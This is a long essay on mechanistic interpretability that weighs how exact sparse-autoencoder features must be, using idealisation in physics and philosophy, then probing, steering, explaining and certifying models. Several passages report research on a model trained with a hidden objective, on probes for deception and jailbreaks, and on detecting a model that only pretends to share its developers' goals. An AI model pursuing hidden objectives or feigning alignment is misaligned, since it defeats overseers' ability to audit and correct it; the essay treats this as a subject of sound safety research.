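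The trained networks also provide evidence that a more accurate explanation yields a better guarantee. If attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, a single rank-one matrix would describe it completely. In these networks, the largest rank-one component was about 620 times as large as the next. Among proofs of the same kind that relied on this component, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks where it was more dominant.

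*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Both of the empty explanations described earlier fail this test. The one-state model gives a very short proof, but the guaranteed accuracy is zero. A lookup table can give a perfect guarantee, but checking it takes as long as running the network on every input. A map that had memorised the answers would presumably have the same problem. However, the guarantee covers only the network's outputs, so two incompatible explanations could still do equally well.

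The main obstacle is how small errors combine. The rank-one approximation of attention is accurate, but the matrix it approximates is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They could not explain why the real errors don't combine that way without multiplying out the matrices, and they suspect that often no short explanation exists. In the modular-addition network, the error bound researchers could prove from the weights was also far above the error they measured.

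A loose guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right but doesn't explain why the leftover noise is harmless. This problem is likely worse in deeper networks, where errors can pass through many layers, as they do in replacement models. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing strict proofs with heuristic estimates that assume typical noise rather than worst-case noise. These estimates would probably be more realistic for larger networks, but they would no longer rule out failures on rare inputs.

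## Idealisation: when an inexact explanation still explains

In a compact proof, every approximation counts against the explanation. But scientists routinely explain things with models that contain idealisations, which are simplifications they know to be false. Philosophers disagree about why idealisations work, and their answers imply different standards for a learned direction.

### The ideal gas law

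The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, measured in moles, with R a constant:

PV = nRT

Physicists can derive the ideal gas law by assuming, falsely, that gas molecules take up no room and don't attract each other. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) in 25 litres at 27°C, the law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions, gives 0.994 bar. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre at the same temperature, the two pressures are 49.9 and 40.0 bar, so the ideal gas law is no longer much use.

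Physicists can predict this failure. As long as the corrections are fairly small,

real pressure ÷ ideal pressure ≈ 1 + (b − a/RT) × n/V

Here b reflects the room the molecules take up and a reflects how strongly they attract each other. For carbon dioxide at this temperature, the bracketed term is about −0.10 litres per mole. The real pressure is therefore about 0.4% below the ideal pressure in the large container and about 20% below it in the small one.

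An SAE also starts from deliberate simplifications. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using one means assuming that features are sparse and lie along directions. Designs such as TopK add the assumption that weak features rarely matter. But nobody has an equivalent of a and b for predicting how wrong these assumptions will be on a given input.

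Suppose a network reads a direction u, and an SAE has learned a direction d at an angle θ to it, as Bricken and colleagues suspected might happen. For an activation x, the reading along d is

d · x = cos θ × (u · x) + sin θ × (v · x)

where v is the direction at right angles to u in the plane of u and d. At 20 degrees, the two factors are 0.94 and 0.34. If the network's variable has a strength of 2 and the activation extends no more than 0.2 either way along v, the reading is between 1.81 and 1.95. If the activation extends −5 along v, the reading drops to 0.17 and the feature seems to be absent.

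Someone who knew the angle, and how far activations extend along v, would have a simplification much like the ideal gas law. Researchers usually know neither, because they don't know u. They can measure an SAE's reconstruction error on any input they try, but a perfect reconstruction doesn't mean that a latent matches a variable, as the class dictionary for eggs and cubes showed. The claim that a latent is one of the network's variables is therefore usually an approximation with an unknown error.

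### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. Many latents could meet this standard. His example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 dots that form five black bars, with varying amounts of random noise on top. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and "five black bars, with the following exceptions" is often shorter. Dennett was writing about beliefs, which help us predict what people will do even if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to a belief.

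The pattern can survive a lot of noise. With the most efficient code, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits on average if 1% of the dots are wrong, and about 730 if 25% are. If 50% are wrong, it takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, so describing the bars saves nothing.

Dennett notes that we sometimes want the exceptions listed, sometimes want to know only how common they are, and sometimes ignore them. Interpretability researchers do the same. The error nodes in an attribution graph list what the transcoder missed on one prompt, explained variance indicates how large the errors are overall, and a latent's label omits them.

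Dennett then imagines two people betting on how a noisy series will continue. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more work for each prediction. Both can get rich. Dennett thinks the choice between such patterns depends on how much errors matter and how much work the calculation takes, and that there may be no further fact about which pattern is right. This could be so even if the two disagreed about a life-or-death decision, provided that each was reliable over the long run.

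By this standard, a learned direction has to make the network's behaviour shorter to describe and easier to predict. Dennett also expects varying a real pattern to make a testable difference, so a direction that only summarises recorded activations isn't enough. The dictionary also counts towards the length of the description. A code that gives every possible picture its own name isn't short, because each name needs 900 bits.

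Measuring the length of the whole description gives a different result from counting active latents. For the objects with ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common, naming one of the 100 combinations takes about 6.6 bits. Naming the colour and shape separately takes the same total, about 3.3 bits each. But the dictionary of combinations contains 100 directions and the dictionary of colours and shapes only 20, so the whole description is shorter with colours and shapes, even though the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that judging SAEs by description length instead of sparsity prevented unwanted feature splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the features unique.

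However, a later layer might use the combinations, so compression alone can't show which units the network uses. Dennett accepts this kind of gap. He made a second set of pictures by scattering dots more densely in some places than others, then repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The results look like the bars, but the process never drew any. He argues that it can be rational to describe the pictures as bars even with good evidence about how they arose.

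### Useful falsehoods and real parts

Dennett thinks idealised models trade accuracy for ease of calculation. Two philosophers of science give them a larger role. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls them felicitous falsehoods, because a model that isn't true can still display a property it shares with the thing it represents, which makes that property easier to understand. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that most phenomena have many causes, and that scientists misrepresent some of them to bring out the causal pattern they are interested in.

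On Elgin's view, a learned direction would have to share with the network whatever property the explanation depends on, but it could differ from the network's variable in ways that don't matter for the explanation's purpose. Potochnik's view implies a more causal test, in which changes along the direction should affect the output in a regular way over some range of conditions, even if the description gets many details of the network wrong.

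Mechanists, such as the philosopher Carl Craver, want an explanation to name the parts that produce a phenomenon, what they do and how they are organised. They count an account that only fits the behaviour as a description, not an explanation. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposes a two-way test in which changing a part should change what the whole system does, and changing what the system does should change the part. If a direction represents refusal, steering along it should affect whether the language model refuses, and a prompt that makes the model refuse should change the activation along that direction.

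The standard explanation of the ideal gas law assumes that molecules have zero volume, which no molecule does. A very strict demand for real parts would rule this explanation out, even though molecules exist and it is wrong only about some of their properties. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a contrasting example, in which the aether pushes a bottle, which pushes a pen off a desk. This explanation has a causal chain, but the chain begins with something that doesn't exist.

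A learned direction that lies 20 degrees from a variable the network reads is an idealisation, like a gas molecule without volume, and a mechanist can accept it where the error is small. The latent for strategic deception in Heimersheim's example is more like the aether, because the imagined model has no such variable, even though the latent predicts deception well in the two games. Dennett could still call it a real pattern, but a mechanist would say that it predicts the model's behaviour without explaining it.

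### Representations and levels

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes a property of the input. Philosophers who study representation call the first a vehicle and the second its content. In "the direction for French text", the direction is the vehicle and being in French is the content.

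An explanation can therefore be inexact in two ways. The direction might differ from the one that later layers read, or the direction might be right but the label wrong, as when a latent labelled "French" tracks any Romance language. Correcting the direction wouldn't correct the label, so a dictionary of exact units could still come with misleading explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, copying the relevant part of an activation from a French text into one from an English text should make the model more likely to treat the English text as French. A direction slightly misaligned with the network's variable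 could satisfy all three conditions, so representing a property doesn't require an exact unit.

Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, and they also explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both are valid mechanistic explanations. Williams and colleagues infer that feature splitting may not be a defect, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They call this approach explanatory pluralism.

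The comparison with biology works for some kinds of splitting. The base64 latent that split in three is plausibly a broad unit made up of narrower ones. But two SAEs of the same size trained with different random seeds often contain latents that neither make up nor explain one another, whereas ion channels explain how a neuron fires. Someone could defend both dictionaries as rival real patterns in Dennett's sense, but appealing to levels of mechanism doesn't justify them, because the mechanist's standard still applies at each level.

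### Tracking the actual mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stricter view, in which an explanation in mechanistic interpretability should concern the model itself, name real entities in it, make testable predictions and trace a causal chain without gaps. They contrast this with explanations that use idealisations to help people understand or predict something but may not correspond to reality.

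Their standard is explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Producing the same outputs as the network makes an explanation behaviourally faithful, but not necessarily explanatorily faithful. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's aphorism that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that the interpreter must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a model needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it. They therefore require the entities in an explanation to be real, but let the accuracy with which it must describe them vary.

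The class dictionary shows that matching activations isn't enough to establish that the entities are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also appeal to interventions and to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if those theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests, it would be very surprising if the network were doing something completely different. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that researchers should be realists about features and that each network has a unique ideal explanation.

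The argument gives some reason to believe a successful explanation but much less reason to believe that only one exists. Success is no miracle if incompatible explanations succeed equally well, as they did in the tiny network that Méloux and colleagues searched. Their test was less demanding than a match at every layer, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, opens with a case in which two teams explained the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they proposed contradictory mechanisms.

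### The unit as a hypothesis

When several units might be right, researchers can use experiments to choose between them. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating exactly what needs explaining, then testing the levels above and below the proposed unit. For example, after finding a neuron that responds to a particular variable, researchers can check whether the variable can still be read from the other neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, task variables can be read from the population even when researchers exclude every individually selective neuron.

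Hu and colleagues also warn that finding a causal effect doesn't establish what a part does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own role. In language models, removing an attention head can understate its role, because later components sometimes compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. They therefore ask researchers to say what operation a part performs, then predict which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

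Combining interventions can reveal how parts work together. When mice prepare a movement, both sides of a region of their motor cortex are active. If researchers briefly silence one side, its activity soon returns to normal, but if they silence both, activity doesn't recover before the end of the delay that precedes the movement. Evidently, each side can restore the other. Two latents in a network could compensate for each other in the same way, so switching off one at a time might make both look unimportant.

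This procedure can distinguish an inaccurate direction from a part that doesn't exist. Suppose researchers suspect that a deception latent is a mixture of power dynamics and rivalry. They can change these two variables separately and see whether the later layers respond to each one or only to the mixture. Depending on the result, they may replace the latent, keep it for a narrower purpose or describe the network at another level. Hu and colleagues expect to repeat the process, so the first unit only needs to be precise enough that a test could show it to be wrong.

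### Where an idealisation fails

A critic could grant all this and still reject the comparison with physics, because physicists know where the ideal gas law fails, while interpretability researchers mostly don't know where their features fail. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that physicists teach each theory together with its limits. A latent's label usually comes with examples of text that activates the latent, but rarely with the range of activation strengths, kinds of text and interventions for which the label holds.

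Researchers can also hide an SAE's failures by adding latents, which usually improves reconstruction of the activations whatever caused the original error. *Evaluating Explanations* compares such unexplained additions to the extra circles, or epicycles, that astronomers once added to planetary orbits. It also points out that some latents have little effect on the model's output, which makes their strengths effectively free parameters. By contrast, the two corrections in the van der Waals equation each stand for a physical effect, and the same values of a and b have to work at every pressure.

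Physicists have not always had a theory of their errors. Robert Boyle published the relation between pressure and volume in 1662, but van der Waals explained why gases depart from it only in 1873. In between, experimenters such as Henri Victor Regnault measured the departures. Engineers could use those measurements without knowing what caused the departures, because the error changes smoothly with pressure and temperature. If it has been measured at 10 and 12 bar, the error at 11 bar is probably between the two.

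The critic's case is hardest to answer here, because prompts don't vary along two smooth scales and nobody knows which quantity corresponds to density. Reconstruction error is a candidate, since it was very high on the scrambled request for password-stealing software that Ameisen and colleagues studied. But it was zero for the blue egg with its colour at 2, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds.

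Still, the objection shows only that researchers need to state the error and scope of their explanations, not that they need exact units. Dennett's discussion of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, illustrates the difference. One simple rule determines each cell's next state exactly. A glider is a pattern of five cells that appears to travel diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rule, and no cell moves, but anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will go without calculating each cell, as long as nothing gets in its way.

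Networks offer a similar check, because researchers have the weights and can run the model to test any particular prediction. But they don't have a list of the things that could interfere with a feature. They can start one by reporting the inputs and interventions they tried and how often the explanation failed. If the explanation makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen prompts, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of prompts drawn in the same way. This error bound doesn't cover prompts designed to cause a failure. A similar limit applies to Chan's method of dividing inputs into cases.

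Finding a network's exact units wouldn't be enough to get such a bound. The circles in the modular-addition network are very probably variables the network itself uses, but the error bound that Yip and colleagues could prove from the weights was still many times the error they measured.

Exact units can give an explanation wider scope. For Bushnaq's animal-drawing network, an explanation in terms of known animals could be accurate for every animal in the data, with a carefully measured error, but only an explanation in terms of the network's own variables would also predict the unicorn.

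## How accurate features must be for probing, steering and auditing

How exact a feature must be depends on what researchers use it for. They can use a roughly correct direction to decide where to look for a problem, but they need more than a list of such directions to establish that a model has no dangerous goals. The table lists five uses from least to most demanding.

| Use | What the features have to get right | What can be wrong or missing |
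|---|---|---|
| Finding a hypothesis | One latent points to something worth checking | Almost everything else |
| Detecting a property | Readings separate inputs that have the property from inputs that don't | Whether the network uses the direction |
| Steering | A push changes the intended behaviour and little else | Whether the network normally uses the direction, and all other features |
| Explaining one output | Later layers used these variables on this input | Features that played no part in the output |
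| Certifying that nothing dangerous is present | Every relevant variable is on the list, with the right label | Only errors too small to matter |

### Finding something to check

Researchers can use a latent that is inexact in every sense to form a hypothesis, as long as they can check the hypothesis another way. At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were collecting examples to train a detector for harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have learned to recognise questions instead of harm. They could confirm this flaw by reading the data, so it didn't matter whether the language model itself had a variable for question marks.

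In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws in public datasets. One latent distinguished AI-written text from human text fairly well, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI-written examples were more likely to end in a full stop. Another latent, active on ungrammatical text, led them to suspect that many labels were wrong in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences from that dataset.

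Neither discovery required an SAE, since an ordinary classifier trained on the activations revealed the same flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested discovery on a harder problem. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, doing whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training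 data, did not. The SAEs' contribution is hard to judge because searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

### Detecting a property

Researchers detect a property with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A probe needs a direction along which inputs with the property score higher than inputs without it. Many directions might work equally well, and the network may not use any of them.

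Researchers still had good reason to expect SAEs to help. An ordinary probe can put weight on every entry of an activation, so it can pick up accidental regularities in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few latents has fewer chances to do so. If those latents also match concepts the model uses, the probe should keep working on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five standard methods, including logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A practitioner wouldn't know in advance which method works best, so for each task they chose the method that did best on held-back examples and then tested it on new ones. They did this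 with and without SAE probes among the options. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. Overall, they beat the other methods on 2.2% of the datasets.

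Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest strength across the whole text instead of its strength on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this change raised the SAE probes' share of wins to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

The results were no better on inputs unlike the training data. One of the eight such tests was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limit. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant to the task raised the score by 0.02 to 0.05 on two of three tasks. This was far less than the scores had fallen on the unfamiliar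 inputs, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

The Google DeepMind team had similar hopes for its detector of harmful requests. The team trained probes on prompts that included some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested them on different jailbreaks. It also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

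An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Smith and colleagues add that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

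Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUC about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The part that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore hardly mattered on familiar prompts, and a test on those alone would have missed the problem. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the drop in AUC on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

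The accuracy a detector needs also depends on how rare the property is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful request it catches. That may be acceptable if a second, more careful check follows, but not if the system blocks everything the detector flags.

### Steering

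Steering can require a more precise direction than detection. A learned direction 20 degrees from the network's variable can still give nearly correct readings if activations extend no more than 0.2 at right angles to the variable. But pushing the activation 10 units along the learned direction moves it 9.4 units along the variable's direction and 3.4 units at right angles to it, far beyond the normal limit of 0.2. Researchers often steer with strengths well above normal, so a misalignment that is harmless for detection can cause noticeable side effects.

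In other ways, steering requires little accuracy. Researchers need only one direction that works, so the rest of the dictionary can be wrong. That direction doesn't have to match a variable, since steering strongly along it can produce the right behaviour by changing several variables at once.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each model). A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

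score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concepts.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
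| SAE latent chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For steering, prompting means telling the model to include the concept, while for detection it means asking another language model whether the concept is present. LoRA retrains the model by adjusting a small number of added weights. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

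The last three rows show that a method can be good at detection but poor at steering. Using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. For SAEs, this may be partly because detection uses a latent's encoder weights while steering uses its decoder direction.

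Wu and colleagues cautioned that the low SAE scores might be partly due to the latents' labels. The concepts came from labels that a language model had written for the latents, and such labels often describe particular words and miss broader meanings. If a latent has the wrong label, steering with it will fail the test even if the steering has a clear, consistent effect.

Jørgensen and Hansen followed up this possibility in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They used SAEs from the same public collection but took their labels from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag but rarely in others. After dropping rare tags and latents with little measured effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. On several of the eleven forums they used, these latents steered Gemma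 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

Prompting still scored higher than SAEs, although the paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their results with LoRA's old score instead of running LoRA on their new concepts. The simpler labels improved prompting, so they might have improved LoRA too.

Besides using new labels, the researchers selected the most promising latents and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. They say that AxBench used the same strength for every concept, but AxBench describes choosing it separately for each concept, so the tuning probably explains little of the improvement. Selection had a clearer effect. A random sample of 100 latents with their original labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, while the selected latents did better even with their original labels.

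Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing the right latents and labeling them correctly. The SAEs were trained the same way, and changing their sparsity had little effect. This makes AxBench's low scores weaker evidence against the directions themselves than they had seemed. But the new result describes only the best-matching latents, not typical ones, and the researchers couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method.

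In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced the basic steering results on Llama 3.1, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also found it difficult to tell apart latents with similar themes. They conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". When they steered with a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. That answer scored 1.5 out of 2. The answer is good evidence that the latent affects talk of alcohol, but few people would want a model that behaves this way.

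### What success and failure on a task can show

A dictionary can contain exactly the variables a network uses and still fail at a task. Suppose Chan's classifier reads colour and shape, and someone wants a probe that picks out blue eggs and red cubes from the four kinds of object. With the property dictionary, a blue egg and a red cube activate "blue", "egg", "red" and "cube" once each between them, and so do a blue cube and a red egg. Any weighted sum of the latents therefore has the same total for both pairs, so no threshold can separate the pairs. The class dictionary doesn't contain the variables the classifier uses, but a probe can do the task by adding its blue-egg and red-cube latents.

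Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case a few latents from even a perfect SAE wouldn't capture it. Alternatively, the model's concepts might be suitable, but the SAE might have missed or distorted them. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise note that even the model's true representations might give a probe only a mild advantage.

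Success on a task doesn't prove that features are exact either. The linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect, but the DeepMind team thinks it might combine many concepts. SAEs with frozen random parts also did well on some tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms what could be considered the true label of a latent. Successful steering shows that the label fits the latent's effect at the strengths they used, but the network might still have no variable that matches the label.

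Task results show whether a method is useful. The DeepMind researchers didn't think their own negative result was enough to change their plans. They became less optimistic about SAEs because other teams had also reported failures, and because they thought tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods should be easier to find if SAEs were a major advance.

### Explaining one output

To explain why a model refused a particular request, researchers need the variables that later layers used on that request. They don't need features for French text or protein chemistry if neither played a part. A dictionary with large gaps can therefore be good enough for a given prompt. A dictionary with a low average error can still fail on a particular prompt, as one did on the scrambled request for password-stealing software.

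A high reading from a probe that detects harmful prompts can't by itself explain why a model refused a request. In the DeepMind experiments, a prompt still counted as harmful when a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied, so the probe's readings were high for both refused and granted requests. To explain a refusal, researchers would have to change the activation on the refused prompt and see whether the model still refused.

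The variables also have to suit the question. The class latents may be enough to explain why the classifier named an object "blue egg" and not "red egg", but not to predict what doubling the colour would do.

### Existence proofs and guarantees

Certification is the most demanding use because it requires knowing what is absent from a model. Some researchers have hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, an approach called enumerative safety. Lewis Smith, the first author of the DeepMind study, argued against relying on it in his earlier essay on the strong feature hypothesis. He distinguished proving that something exists in a model from giving an exhaustive guarantee about the model.

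If researchers find a direction for deception and confirm by experiment that the model uses it, the finding holds even if the dictionary lacks other features. But if they find no such direction, the model may have none, or the dictionary may lack it.

If researchers don't know how many features their dictionary misses, they can't tell how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure them. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous feature. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the dictionary would reveal 90% of such features, but only to about 9% if it would reveal 10% of them.

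The overlap between two SAE dictionaries is not a reliable basis for estimating how many features a model has. Ecologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Applied to the two Llama dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared, which had 131,000 latents each and shared 30% of them, this method gives 131,000/0.3, or about 440,000 features. But it assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, and in tests on artificial data SAEs found mainly the most common ones. A dangerous feature that is rarely active would be among the easiest to miss. The two dictionaries may also have divided the same region of activation space in different ways, in which case there is no fixed set of features to count.

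Even a complete dictionary could mislead people who rely on its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Smith's point about tacit representation also applies to goals. Many animals behave as though trying to leave as many descendants as possible, because evolution has given them a large number of separate habits that tend to have that result. No part of the animal has to represent the goal. If a language model had a dangerous tendency of this kind, a perfect list of its explicit features might not include it. To find it, researchers would also have to understand how the features work together.

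A guarantee would have to cover everything in the activations that can affect the dangerous behaviour, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, but it wouldn't require a unique dictionary.

### Useful approximations or full reverse engineering

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out what they called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. They argued that attempts to reverse-engineer large language models completely had made too little progress, and proposed working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks with clear results. Under this approach, researchers can use whatever method works, and a linear probe may be preferable to an SAE even if nobody knows what the probe's direction represents.

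Earlier that year, Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, had given a similar reason for making SAE research a lower priority. They doubted that current SAEs were close to finding a model's true concepts and were unsure whether such concepts exist. But they thought "a decent approximation" to the model's computation might be enough to debug strange behaviour or detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploration and thought research on them should focus on their known flaws rather than on small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity.

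Those who still want full reverse engineering can answer that the field pursued a very ambitious goal for only about four years, when it might reasonably take decades. They can add that a task measures progress only if researchers can check the answers. The DeepMind team had thousands of prompts that they knew to be harmful or harmless, but nobody has a comparable collection of verified examples of a capable model secretly planning to deceive its developers. A probe trained on artificial examples might fail on real deception, as the deception latent from the strategy games would fail in a salary negotiation.

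Pragmatists reply that a detector can be useful without providing a guarantee, especially alongside other safeguards. This argument is strong for detection and debugging, where an error means a missed case or a wasted investigation and researchers can estimate how often errors happen. It is much weaker for certification, because researchers can improve a detector's score without learning about problems it was never trained to find. But the ambitious programme hasn't produced a certificate for a language model either. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues guarantee how a network behaves, but only for tiny transformers that find the largest of four numbers.
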